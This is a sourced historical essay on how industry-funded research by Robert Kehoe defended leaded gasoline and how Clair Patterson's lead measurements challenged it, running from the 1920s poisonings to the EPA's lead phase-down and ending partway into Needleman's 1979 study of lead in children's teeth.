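# Clair Patterson, the lead industry and the comparison with AI research

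## Leaded gasoline and the research its makers paid for

In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He was challenging a view of lead's safety that rested largely on research the makers of leaded gasoline had paid for. He lost funding from the oil industry, and the United States later phased lead out of gasoline. People who argue about AI research cite the case because AI companies also pay for research on the safety of their own products.

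### Engine knock and tetraethyl lead

A gasoline engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before the spark lights it. But in the automobile engines of the 1910s, high compression made the mixture burn in a sudden burst, which drivers heard as a "knock" when they climbed a hill. In the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Charles Kettering, who headed research at General Motors, said the mixture then burned at sixty to seventy times the normal rate. He also estimated that cars of the day used about 5 percent of the energy in their gasoline.

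General Motors trailed Ford in sales and wanted to win buyers with faster, more powerful cars, so it needed a fuel that did not knock. On December 9, 1921, researchers at its laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried tetraethyl lead in a test engine, and it ran more quietly and with more power, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*.

Alcohol also stopped knock. Two months before the Dayton test, Thomas Midgley, the chemist who led the work, drove a high-compression car to a meeting of engineers in Indianapolis on gasoline blended with 30 percent alcohol. He praised alcohol there but warned that it would cost two dollars a gallon. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a history written for the European Environment Agency, judge that alcohol would also have been much less profitable for General Motors. Once the company had invested in tetraethyl lead, Midgley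 and Kettering denied that any alternative existed, a claim that Kovarik, in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, calls false. The price of alcohol was a legitimate reason to prefer lead, but it does not excuse their denial.

Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. The next year General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to make and market the lead additive. They kept the word "lead" out of its name and its advertising.

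### The poisonings and the 1925 conference

The body can absorb pure tetraethyl lead through the skin and its vapor through the lungs. Men who made it began to die in September 1923, first at the General Motors site in Dayton and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Workers at Deepwater called their building "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that were not there. In late October 1924, five of the 49 men at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey died within days of one another, and 35 more suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) gives 13 to 15 deaths across the three sites, while *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik) gives at least 17. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline.

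By then General Motors was paying for a government study of the exhaust. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), traced the contract with the U.S. Bureau of Mines through the federal archives. In September 1923 the bureau agreed not to give the press progress reports, though it remained fairly free to publish its final conclusions. In June 1924 General Motors got the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later Ethyl asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", and the bureau agreed, which gave the company a veto. The day after the fifth Bayway worker died, the bureau announced that it had found no danger to the public.

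Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, told the bureau that its report was inadequate. The *American Journal of Public Health*, by contrast, carried an unsigned editorial that endorsed the "complete safety" of leaded gasoline for the public. Its author was Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who sat on the journal's editorial committee and was also a consultant to Ethyl. Rosner (2026), in *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us*, describes how the journal's editors learned this sixty years later and published what amounted to an apology. (Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead and other pollutants; the evidence about Hayhurst comes from Hayhurst's own letters.)

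Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference in Washington for May 20, 1925. He had no power to ban anything and told the participants so. The sharpest critic in the room was Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on poison gases during the First World War. Henderson calculated from his own measurements of exhaust that a man who spent ten hours in the air of a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead. One toxicologist estimated that a milligram a day would almost certainly poison a man. Henderson had also predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates that warning to a speech a month before the conference, though several histories place it at the conference itself.

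Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, worried more about lead in the streets than in the factories. A company could control conditions in a plant, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" Her colleague Joseph Aub calculated that if all American gasoline contained the additive, cars would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year. Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, answered that the country needed better fuel and called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God".

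Ethyl suspended sales that month, and Cumming appointed a committee of seven scientists. In about seven months they examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline and others who did not. They found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel. They also warned that longer use might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and they urged Congress to fund continued research under the Surgeon General. The Public Health Service never took up that research. Sales resumed in June 1926, and the industry paid for the further studies.

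### Kehoe's laboratory and its control groups

Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati, carried out those studies. Kettering had hired him in 1924 to investigate the poisonings at the plants. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors then gave $130,000 to found the Kettering Laboratory at the university, which Kehoe directed while also serving as Ethyl's medical director. According to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), the industry financed most of his research and paid his whole salary except for one dollar a year from the university.

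Needleman writes that Kehoe held an almost complete monopoly on data about lead for half a century. Needleman's account of Kehoe is an opponent's, since the lead industry attacked him for a 1979 study that linked lead in children's teeth to lower IQ. But Kehoe himself called his laboratory "the only source of new information on this subject" in a letter to the president of his university.

Kehoe's case for leaded gasoline began with the finding that everyone carries lead. To learn whether the additive, tetraethyl lead, adds lead to the body, an investigator has to compare exposed people with a control group of similar people who are not exposed. Kehoe tested Dayton workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead, found lead in their excreta too, and concluded that it was a "normal" part of the human body. But these men worked in the same plant and could breathe the same fumes. If the controls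 have also absorbed lead, the difference between the groups shrinks and the additive's effect seems to vanish.

According to the transcript of the 1925 conference, Kehoe said he had also taken controls from farther away, at an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold leaded gasoline. His staff asked each man about past work with lead. The samples still contained lead, which Kehoe said surprised him as much as anybody in the room. His critics did not believe the result. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, said something must have gone wrong technically, since careful work elsewhere had seldom found lead in people with no history of exposure. Aub had analyzed bone from 26 amputations and found lead in only seven, most of them from people with a known exposure.

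To answer such objections, Kehoe went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from traffic and industry. The villagers also had lead in their bodies, which he took as proof that lead was natural to human beings. But they cooked in and ate from ceramic dishes that contained lead. Kehoe had found this lead in his own tests and, according to Needleman, dismissed it.

A third fault was contamination in the laboratory. The chemicals, instruments and air that Kehoe's staff worked with all contained lead, which raised the reading of every sample, whoever it came from. Patterson exposed this error decades later, using a laboratory clean enough to avoid it. Kehoe had met a similar problem before the 1925 conference. He had painted some guinea pigs with leaded gasoline and left others untreated, but when he analyzed them, both groups held practically the same amount of lead. He found that dust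 from old cans of concentrated fluid, stored in the same room, had reached the animals and their food, and he told the conference that this had spoiled the experiment. Henderson replied that lead would reach the public unnoticed in much the same way.

Kehoe needed two more claims to get from "everyone has lead" to "lead does no harm at ordinary levels". One was that the body comes to excrete as much lead as it takes in. He fed volunteers known amounts of lead, or had them breathe it in a chamber, and reported that in most cases their intake and excretion reached an equilibrium. If so, steady exposure would not make lead accumulate without limit. But equilibrium means only that the amount in the body has stopped rising. It doesn't show how much lead has built up by then, mostly in the bones, or what effects that amount has.

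The other claim was the threshold view, that lead does no harm below the level at which clinical poisoning appears. In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate subcommittee that doctors had not found lead poisoning in infants and young children with less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood, or roughly 80 micrograms per deciliter in today's units. He put the safe limit for air at about 100 micrograms per cubic meter, when city air held around one. This apparently large margin depended on counting only illness that a physician could recognize. Edsall had objected to that in 1925, saying that vague ill health is far more common than the classic signs among people who work with lead. Needleman and Gee report damage to the developing brain at 5 micrograms per deciliter and lower, with no known safe threshold.

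### The "show me the data" rule

Kehoe could defend these conclusions for so long partly because of a bargain he had proposed in 1925. He promised the conference that the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline as soon as anyone showed an actual danger to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinions". Nriagu calls this the "show me the data" paradigm and, drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, explains why it favored Ethyl whether or not the fuel was harmful. The company would have been right to sell a harmless fuel, and it would go on selling a harmful one for the decades that proof would take, while the public carried the risk.

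The rule required critics to prove that lead was harmful. To show harm from small doses, they would have needed long studies of many people and very exact chemistry. The government did not pay for that work, and the companies paid Kehoe. Outside studies had gaps, as all studies do, and the industry could treat each gap as a reason to wait. In 1975 J. F. Cole, a defender of leaded gasoline, still wrote that the search for evidence against lead had "produced nothing of substance". By then American gasoline had been using more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

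Some of the doctors in 1925 had wanted the opposite rule. M. DeM. Touart, whose hospital had treated the Bayway victims, said that the fuel was under suspicion and that the companies should withhold it until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous. Taken literally, his rule is as hard to satisfy as Kehoe's, since nobody can prove that a substance never harms anyone. The choice between the two rules decided whether the public would risk being poisoned or the companies would lose sales while the fuel's safety was uncertain.

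Nriagu goes further and writes that Kehoe knew his promise was worthless, but he cites no document to support this. The argument does not depend on this claim, because the rule would have protected Ethyl just as well if Kehoe had been sincere.

### The case for Kehoe

A good deal suggests that Kehoe meant it. People outside the industry also demanded evidence. Haven Emerson, a public health professor at Columbia who took the danger seriously, told the same conference that officials should not act until laboratory and clinical findings were reasonably conclusive. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban. The critics had sound reasons to worry but few measurements of their own to counter Kehoe's.

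Kehoe also worked on the hazard that was killing people. He recommended precautions at the plants and reported that gas masks had cut illness among the men under his care. On the advice of a medical committee, Ethyl stopped supplying garages with the concentrated fluid and confined the mixing to places that could control it. The plants were still not safe in 1925. Edsall pointed out that, by Kehoe's own count, 18 of 100 exposed men had shown possible signs of mild poisoning since the previous August. But Edsall, too, believed careful management could make the manufacture reasonably safe.

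Kehoe also did not hide awkward results at that stage. He volunteered the story of the spoiled guinea-pig experiment. In the Columbus study, one man took the histories, another did the physical examinations without seeing them, and the laboratory received samples marked only with names and numbers, a sensible guard against bias. Aub and other critics thought that ordinary people carried no lead, but Kehoe correctly said that they did. Patterson later agreed that lead was everywhere and disputed only that it came from natural sources.

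Kehoe told the conference that his data were not "conclusive in any way" and that the work should go further. The companies paid him to continue it, and for about forty years almost nobody with other funding did such research.

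## How Patterson measured natural lead and challenged Kehoe

Patterson first measured lead as a way to date rocks. In the late 1940s he was a graduate student at the University of Chicago, where the geochemist Harrison Brown asked him and a fellow student, George Tilton, to find a way to date zircons, crystals about the size of a pinhead that occur in granite. A zircon takes in uranium when it forms but no lead. The uranium then decays into lead at a known rate, so the amounts of the two metals give the crystal's age. Tilton measured the uranium and Patterson measured the lead.

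### Too much lead in the zircons

Brown got the two students a granite of known age to test the method on. It had formed at the same time as a uranium ore that others had dated. They used the age and Tilton's uranium measurements to calculate how much lead each zircon should hold, but Patterson kept finding more. Patterson (1995) recalled in *Clair C. Patterson*, an interview for Caltech's archives, that he was working with micrograms of lead, a thousandth of what earlier investigators had used. A trace of stray lead too small to matter in a large sample of ore could exceed the zircon's own lead.

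Patterson spent years tracing where the extra lead came from. Each test of a possible source added lead of its own, so he had to solve simultaneous equations to separate the two amounts. He found lead in every industrial product he used, and on people. He compared them to Pigpen, the comic-strip character who walks in a cloud of dirt, and said that the lead from one visitor's hair would contaminate a whole laboratory. He did not trust the purity of the chemicals he bought, so he redistilled them, as a 1957 photograph in Smith (2015), *Getting the lead out*, shows. In the laboratory he built at Caltech, he filtered the air, purified the water and had his staff wear gowns and masks.

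The clean laboratory let Patterson date the Earth. Iron meteorites contain no uranium, so their lead still has the mix of isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in mass) that it had when the solar system formed. He measured that mix in a meteorite from Arizona and used it as the starting point for his calculation. In 1956 he published an age of 4.55 billion years, according to Caltech.

By then he also believed that the tens of thousands of lead measurements in the scientific literature were wrong. When he measured the zircons, he had known in advance how much lead they should contain, so he could tell when his own laboratory was adding lead. Other people who measured lead seldom had such a check.

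### Lead in the ocean

Patterson next wanted to use lead to trace how the continents had eroded into the sea. Plankton pick up lead dissolved in seawater, and their remains sink and turn into new minerals in the mud over thousands of years. Patterson found that weak acid drew the lead out of these minerals and left behind the lead in clay that rivers had washed in. Scientists at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography gave him cores from across the Pacific floor and had a way to date the layers, so he could calculate how much dissolved lead had settled on each square centimeter of seabed per year, millions of years ago.

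To estimate the modern rate, he multiplied other people's measurements of lead in rivers by the volume of river water that reaches the sea each year. The result was about 100 times the ancient rate. This gave him a reason to look further, but he thought the people who had measured the rivers did not know how to measure lead, so the gap might have come from contamination in their measurements.

Patterson went to sea to measure the lead in the water himself. Off southern California, he and M. Tatsumoto of the U.S. Geological Survey found far more lead near the surface than in deep water, and he and T. J. Chow found the same pattern elsewhere in the Pacific. Surface water mixes very slowly with the water below, so lead that had arrived recently would still be near the top.

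Patterson later supported this reading with two comparisons. Strontium-90 and cesium-137, which nuclear tests had scattered over the previous two decades, were also concentrated near the surface. Barium, which industry hardly used, was scarce at the surface and increased with depth. He published both comparisons in a 1968 issue of the magazine *Scientist and Citizen*. The Lead Industries Association, a trade group, told its directors that the issue was "misleading and extremely objectionable". Its letter, *"Scientist and Citizen" Publication Report on Lead Intoxication and LIA's Reaction* (1968), survives with a copy of the issue.

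When Patterson extended his measurements to all the oceans, he calculated that leaded gasoline had released more than enough lead to explain the excess. He then used isotopes to test whether gasoline was the source. Lead from different ores has different mixes of isotopes, depending on how much uranium and thorium decayed alongside it. In the winter of 1962–63, he and Tatsumoto collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen in northern California. The lead isotopes in the snow matched those in the air of Los Angeles, 500 miles to the south, and in gasoline from San Diego, but not those in prehistoric mud off the California coast.

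### The biopurification argument

Patterson still did not know how much lead a human body would hold without industry. He worked on that question in the early 1960s, during a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he was supposed to be lecturing on the history of lead in the Earth, and he called his answer biopurification.

People get their calcium from rock, by way of soil, plants and animals. Barium is chemically similar and travels with it, but barium is poisonous, and living things have evolved to take up the calcium and leave most of the barium behind. In Patterson's example of the gut, food contains 100 units of calcium and one of barium. About 90 units of the calcium pass into the blood, but only about 0.05 units of the barium, so the ratio of barium to calcium drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,800. Other steps must filter less sharply, because the ratio falls only about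 100-fold from rock to people. Patterson could estimate the filtering because scientists studying fallout from bomb tests had followed radioactive barium and strontium from cows' hay into their milk.

He then made the same comparison for lead, which also follows calcium through the body and ends up almost entirely in bone. The ratio of lead to calcium in people turned out to be about the same as in rock:

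- barium-to-calcium ratio, people compared with rock: about 1/100
- lead-to-calcium ratio, people compared with rock: about 1
- excess of lead, if living things exclude lead as well as they exclude barium: 1 ÷ 1/100 = 100

The argument depends on that assumption, which Patterson supported in his 1965 paper by comparing lead with a wider group of metals, including strontium, tin, mercury and thallium, and inferring from their chemistry how much lead the body should naturally hold. He also relied on analyses of lead in human bone by others, who he thought "couldn't even measure lead properly". Contamination would have raised their readings and exaggerated the excess.

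Decades later, Patterson tested his estimate on ancient skeletons. Buried bone absorbs lead from damp soil because lead phosphate is more stable than the calcium phosphate in bone. Ribs, whose crystals have a large surface area for their mass, absorb the most, and tooth enamel the least. Patterson's group first analyzed about a dozen modern bodies and found roughly the same concentration of lead in teeth, long bones and ribs. They then analyzed Native American remains from two sites in the Southwest whose people had not smelted metal or glazed pottery. In these remains, the lead concentration varied about 100-fold between kinds of bone, so most of the lead had come from the soil. The group used barium to correct for this and took the small amount of lead that remained in the tooth enamel as the natural level. Modern Americans had about 1,000 times as much, rather than the 100 times Patterson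 had estimated.

### The 1965 paper

Katharine Boucot, editor of the *Archives of Environmental Health*, invited Patterson to write an editorial on lead pollution. He sent a long article, "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man", which she published in September 1965. The table below gives its main estimates as they appear in Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October 1965, and in Patterson's 1968 article. The natural lead level is what people carried before they mined and smelted lead, and the typical level is what Americans carried in the 1960s.

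| | Natural | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| Lead taken in per day | 20.5 micrograms | 412 (rural non-smoker) to 461 (urban smoker) micrograms |
| Absorbed from food per day | 1 microgram | 20 micrograms |
| Absorbed from water per day | 0.05 micrograms | 1 microgram |
| Absorbed from air per day | 0.004 micrograms | 1 (rural) to 10 (urban) micrograms |
| Absorbed from 1½ packs of cigarettes per day | none | 10 micrograms |
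| Body burden | 2 milligrams | 200 milligrams |
| Lead in blood | 0.0025 parts per million | 0.25 parts per million |

In these figures, city air is a larger source of absorbed lead than the amount inhaled suggests. A city dweller swallowed about 400 micrograms of lead a day in food and inhaled only 26. But the body absorbs about 5 percent of the lead in food and about 40 percent of the lead in air, so air supplied about half as much absorbed lead as food did.

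Patterson put the limit for lead poisoning at 0.5 to 0.8 parts per million in blood. The average American's blood contained 0.25 parts per million (roughly 25 micrograms per deciliter in today's units), a third to a half of that limit. He concluded that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult" and called for an end to lead in gasoline, insecticides, food-can solder, water pipes, glazes and paint.

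Patterson inferred the figures in the natural column. For blood, he assumed that lead divides between blood and bone in the same proportion at low levels as at high ones. He wrote in 1968 that his estimates "cannot carry the weight of direct observation". A hundredfold excess is a good reason to look for harm, but he had no evidence that typical levels made anyone ill. Caltech's summary said only that people with less lead than a poisoned patient might have milder brain damage.

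The paper did not rely on the long record from Greenland ice either, though popular accounts often merge the two. Patterson flew to Greenland for the main collection in July 1965, after Kehoe had reviewed the manuscript. By October he had early samples that showed lead rising in recent decades, and he, Chow and M. Murozumi published the full series in 1969. Workers in plastic suits used acid-cleaned tools to cut blocks from the wall of a tunnel that went more than 300 feet below the surface. The team made about 400 lead analyses to produce a curve of sixteen points.

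The snow of 1750 contained about 20 micrograms of lead per ton. The figure was 80 for 1940 and 210 for 1965. Sea salt and calcium in the same ice hardly changed, so dirtier air in general could not explain the rise. In Antarctica, far from most of the world's smelters and cars, the highest reading was about equal to Greenland's lowest, from 800 B.C. (In the 1995 interview Patterson remembered a 200- or 300-fold rise since the 1700s. His own figures give about tenfold.)

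### Kehoe's review and the replies

Boucot had sent the manuscript to Kehoe for review. In a letter of April 16, 1965, which Needleman quotes, Kehoe called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology and his inferences about natural lead "remarkably naive". He nevertheless recommended publication, partly so that Patterson would "display these faults" and partly because he thought the issue was real and could not be ignored. He also credited Patterson with examining how people had changed the chemistry of their surroundings and their own bodies. Kehoe wrote that the human body could apparently adapt to such changes in the case of lead. Patterson thought a few thousand years were far too short for people to evolve a tolerance.

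Toxicologists angrily attacked Patterson for leaving his own field and Boucot for publishing his paper, but Kehoe defended her decision in a detailed reply that September. He accepted that modern people were exposed to considerably more lead than primitive people had been, though he disputed how much more. He also raised fair questions about the weakest part of the paper. He asked why Patterson had left lithium, magnesium and aluminum out of some of his comparisons, and how he could calculate natural amounts of germanium and thallium, which chemists had not found in the human body under ordinary conditions.

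Kehoe also defended his survey of Mexican villagers. He argued that their glazed pottery, seasoned by years of use, gave off very little lead, and that most of the extra lead in their food came from soil dust, which people have always eaten. He estimated that the villagers carried 40 to 60 milligrams of lead in their bodies. If that was close to the natural amount, Americans had three to five times as much lead as they should, rather than 100 times. Patterson's later work on bones counts heavily against this, because the ancient people of the Southwest must have eaten dust too, and they had about a thousandth of the lead in modern Americans.

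### The 1966 Senate hearings

In June 1966 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie took up the question as part of its work on air pollution. The Surgeon General, William Stewart, testified that low exposures might do subtle harm, especially to children and pregnant women. Kehoe testified on June 9 and Patterson about a week later.

Muskie wanted to know whether city air was getting worse. Kehoe said that in Cincinnati the lead in the air had fallen since the Second World War. According to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Hearings Before the Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution* (1966), he attributed this to the city burning its coal more cleanly. Muskie saw that this explanation had no bearing on lead from cars. After several more questions, Kehoe agreed that more cars would put more lead into the atmosphere as a whole, though he expected new roads to spread it out. Needleman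 adds that the early Cincinnati samples came disproportionately from industrial sites, which may account for the fall.

Patterson answered with figures from the National Air Sampling Network, which showed lead rising in the same city. He also said that people in cities had 0.17 parts per million of lead in their blood, compared with 0.11 for people elsewhere, and that food did not explain the difference. The trend in the air was uncertain, since a joint government and industry survey of three cities had found no consistent change over five years. The difference in blood was better evidence that air was a source of the lead. In 1967 two California health officials, John Goldsmith and Alfred Hexter, used data from that survey and from Kehoe to show that blood lead rose predictably with the lead people breathed.

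Kehoe and Patterson differed less over how much lead people were absorbing than over what to compare it with. Kehoe testified that an average adult absorbed about 30 micrograms of lead a day from food and drink and 20 to 30 from air, which gives air a larger share than Patterson's table does. He told the senators that people had never been able to avoid absorbing lead, and he called the usual level "normal". Patterson wanted to call it "typical" and to keep "natural" for the level before people contaminated their surroundings. When Muskie asked whether these categories were a logical way to proceed, Patterson replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." Kehoe had written in his September reply that doctors used "normal" to mean only "usual", and he considered the point minor. But people can easily take "normal" to mean "harmless".

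Muskie also asked Kehoe several times whether, leaving cost aside, a harmless substitute for lead would be better for health. Kehoe would not accept the premise, arguing that nobody would know as much about a new additive as he knew about lead. He said he believed in investigating every material before its release. He finally said he "would be glad to trade any risk for the certainty of safety".

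Kehoe defended his threshold view with thirty years of observing lead workers. He said he had found no poisoning, and no lesser injury that he could detect, in plants that kept exposure within the limits he considered safe. He admitted that this was "not absolute proof". Muskie asked whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning. In the U.S. Senate transcript, Kehoe first says, "Not certain about it", and calls his view a matter of probabilities. Needleman's account leaves this out and includes only Kehoe's reply that he had more experience in the field than anyone alive, which makes him sound more dogmatic than he was on this point.

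Patterson told the subcommittee that the body responds to a poison along a continuum, with classical poisoning at one extreme and "no abrupt change between a response and no response". The principle is sound, and most toxicologists would now accept it for lead, but Patterson was reasoning from general biology and had no patients to cite as evidence. Harriet Hardy, a specialist in occupational medicine who testified on the same morning as Kehoe, made a narrower case in an article that *Scientist and Citizen* adapted in 1968. She wrote that a threshold might predict when clinical symptoms would appear but did not rule out damage below it. Doctors might have missed such damage because they did not know what to look for.

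Her best evidence came from R. K. Byers, a pediatric neurologist who had treated children whom hospitals had sent home as cured of lead poisoning. The children later misbehaved or failed to learn at school, although none had ever had acute inflammation of the brain. But all of them had been ill with lead poisoning, so their cases could not show whether the typical level of lead harmed a healthy child.

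## The lost contracts and the removal of lead from gasoline

The oil industry helped pay for the research that traced lead in the ocean to gasoline, a fact that popular accounts of Patterson often leave out. Harrison Brown, who had brought Patterson to Caltech, arranged the money. Patterson was bad at raising funds. His proposals explained how he hoped to trace the history of the continents, and sponsors turned them down. Brown described the same research in terms of what each sponsor wanted. He told the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of nuclear power and weapons, that ordinary granite could supply uranium. He then persuaded a consortium of oil companies that lead isotopes could help them identify the layers in a drill core and so find oil. Patterson recalled in 1995 that the companies gave "huge amounts" every year for work that had nothing to do with oil.

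On December 22, 1963, Caltech announced in a press release that lead, apparently from car exhaust, was raining into the northern oceans at 50 times the natural rate. The release also warned that lead in city air might be a serious health hazard. It named four sponsors: the American Petroleum Institute (the oil companies' trade association), the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Science Foundation and the U.S. Public Health Service. A copy survives with the Lead Industries Association's *Lead in the Ocean*, a memo the trade group sent its members in February 1964. The oil money evidently did not stop Patterson from publishing a result that threatened his sponsors' product, though by his account they retaliated afterwards.

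### The evidence of retaliation

Patterson described the retaliation in a letter to Needleman on August 5, 1992, almost three decades after the events. According to Needleman's account of the letter, a group from Ethyl visited Patterson and tried to "buy me out through research support" that would yield results favorable to the company. Patterson responded with a lecture, predicting that future scientists would show that Ethyl was poisoning people and that this would shut it down. After the meeting, the Public Health Service did not renew his long-standing contract, and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew a substantial contract. Some of Caltech's trustees also visited the chairman of his department and tried to get him fired.

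In the 1995 interview, Patterson said that the oil companies stopped funding him and then pressed the Atomic Energy Commission, which was still giving him some money, to do the same. He did not mention the Ethyl offer, the Public Health Service contract or the trustees when he described the lost funding there.

He was also vague about when the break came. He once said it followed his finding that gasoline could account for the lead in the oceans, which would put it around 1963. Later he said the oil companies "really" shot him down over the 1965 biopurification paper, and Needleman's account gives the same order. Patterson also remembered having to raise his own money once Brown moved to Caltech's humanities building. An editor's note in *Duck Soup and Lead* (Patterson, 1997), the magazine version of the interview, dates Brown's joint appointment to 1967.

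The Lead Industries Association memo is better evidence of what the companies did, because the industry wrote it at the time for its own members. Donald Fowler, the association's director of health and safety, and Donald Diggs of DuPont each visited Patterson in January 1964. They agreed with him to exchange new information, but he kept his view that an immediate ban on leaded fuel "seems called for". Later that month, Fowler met the makers of lead additives at Kehoe's office to discuss the "Patterson Case" and decide what to do. They questioned Patterson's conclusions about public health but not his competence in his own field, and they agreed that Kehoe should talk to him. The association was also contacting newspaper science editors to promote Kehoe's studies.

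The memo mentions no offer of money and no attempt to cut Patterson's funding. This is only weak evidence against his account, because a trade group would be unlikely to announce such things in a circular, and Ethyl may have visited separately. Records from the time establish that the oil industry funded Patterson and that lead companies coordinated a response to him. The oil money probably ended, as he said in both accounts. His findings are a plausible reason, but he also said that Brown distanced himself and stopped seeking the money, so the companies may not have been the only ones to pull back.

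Patterson is the only source for the Ethyl offer, the trustees' visit, the pressure on the Atomic Energy Commission and the loss of the Public Health Service contract. If he did lose that contract, the loss did not cut him off from federal health money, because he later had grants from the National Institutes of Health, an agency within the Public Health Service.

Contracts or letters from the 1960s could settle much of this. The Online Archive of California's *Section I*, a list of folders in Patterson's papers at Caltech, includes his correspondence with the Atomic Energy Commission from 1962 to 1966 and with Fowler from 1964 to 1969. It also refers to research files on the American Petroleum Institute.

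### How Patterson kept working

Patterson had no tenure to protect him. He did not think a scientist should aim for it, and he accepted a professorship only in 1989. But according to *Robert Phillip Sharp Oral History Interview*, he had the support of Robert Sharp, who chaired Caltech's geology division from 1952 to 1968. Sharp would therefore have been the chairman the trustees approached. Patterson said that Sharp "did his best" to protect him from the oil companies, which fits the story about the trustees but does not confirm it. After Patterson spent a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sharp feared he would leave and raised his salary.

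Other federal agencies replaced the lost money. Patterson got grants from the National Science Foundation, perhaps with Sharp's help, and later from the National Institutes of Health and its parent department. He still wrote proposals that sponsors disliked, so he worked with scientists at other universities who wrote better ones. The joint grants paid for the fieldwork, his laboratory and his visiting colleagues. In return, his partners could cite his results when they applied for more money. The military flew his teams and equipment to the polar regions.

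His partners needed him because few people could measure such small amounts of lead. The snow in Greenland contained about a thousand times less lead than the "pure" water in most laboratories, so scientists came to Caltech from Britain, France, Japan and Australia to learn his methods. The difficulty of the measurements also kept other people from checking his results. Patterson thought other laboratories did not begin measuring lead in snow reliably until about 1980, and until then the Greenland record depended on his laboratory alone.

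### The National Research Council reports

In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the health effects of lead in air. The council's staff chose the committee by asking people they knew for names. They left out Patterson, his colleague T. J. Chow, the California epidemiologist John Goldsmith and Harry Schroeder of Dartmouth, who had studied how low doses of lead affected generations of animals. A staff member told a *Science* reporter that Goldsmith and Schroeder might disrupt the committee's work.

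The committee's consultants, by contrast, included Kehoe and a colleague from his laboratory, three men from DuPont and one from Ethyl. According to Needleman, the committee asked Gordon Stopps of DuPont, who had argued for years that tetraethyl lead was harmless, to write the sections on lead additives and on disease in adults. Harriet Hardy complained about the bias. Chow, who later became a consultant to the committee, objected to letting employees write about their own companies' products. The staff replied that members served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers.

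The council released the report in 1971 and published it as a book, *Airborne Lead in Perspective*, in 1972. The report found no conclusive evidence that low concentrations of lead in air, below about 2 micrograms per cubic meter, raised the lead in people's blood, and no convincing evidence that low levels were toxic. The industry presented this as evidence that airborne lead was safe. Tilton (1998), a former fellow student of Patterson's, recounts in *Clair Cameron Patterson* that critics accused the committee of relying too heavily on industrial scientists.

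In 1978 the council formed a second committee, which included Patterson. The committee reported in 1980 that typical lead concentrations in air were 10 to 100 times the natural background, and 1,000 to 10,000 times for people in cities. The majority wanted to reduce the danger to urban children but also asked for more research on how close typical levels in adults came to toxic ones.

Patterson thought this far too weak and wrote a 78-page dissent, which the council printed in the same volume. He argued that the danger was already clear enough to start removing lead from gasoline and most of the other products he had named in 1965. He also wrote that lead levels in human cells were now high enough that they were probably causing harm. Needleman, who admired him, calls that claim "semi-scientific" because Patterson had no direct evidence for it. Eight years later, two biochemists found that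 tiny amounts of lead could activate an enzyme that normally responds to calcium, which made the claim more plausible.

### Catalytic converters and the first health rule

The federal government had started to remove lead from gasoline before either side won the scientific argument. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust by 90 percent, starting with 1975 models. General Motors planned to do this with the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over metals such as platinum that help the exhaust finish burning. Lead coats the metal and ruins the converter, so General Motors, which had introduced leaded gasoline, now needed cars to run without it. The company also had less to lose, since it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

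In January 1973 the EPA ordered larger gas stations to offer an unleaded grade by July 1974, in time for the new cars with catalytic converters. For this rule, the agency had to show only that lead damaged the converters, not that it harmed people.

The Clean Air Act also let the EPA restrict any additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In December 1973 the agency used that power to announce a phased cut of 60 to 65 percent in gasoline lead. Ethyl and other manufacturers sued, arguing that the agency had to prove that lead from gasoline caused actual harm. Two of three appeals judges in Washington sided with them in January 1975, but the full court reversed that decision in March 1976 by five votes to four.

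The majority in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* held that a significant risk of harm was enough to justify regulation. It also let the agency treat lead from gasoline as adding to the lead people already absorbed from food and other sources. The companies could therefore no longer rely on Kehoe's "show me the data" rule.

### Children's teeth and the national blood survey

The health rule was still based on limited evidence about children who had never been ill from lead. Needleman and colleagues supplied stronger evidence in 1979. They asked first- and second-grade children in two towns near Boston for their shed baby teeth, because dentine, the layer under the enamel, stores lead from years of exposure. They compared 58 children with high dentine lead and 100 with low. The examiners did not know which group each child was in.

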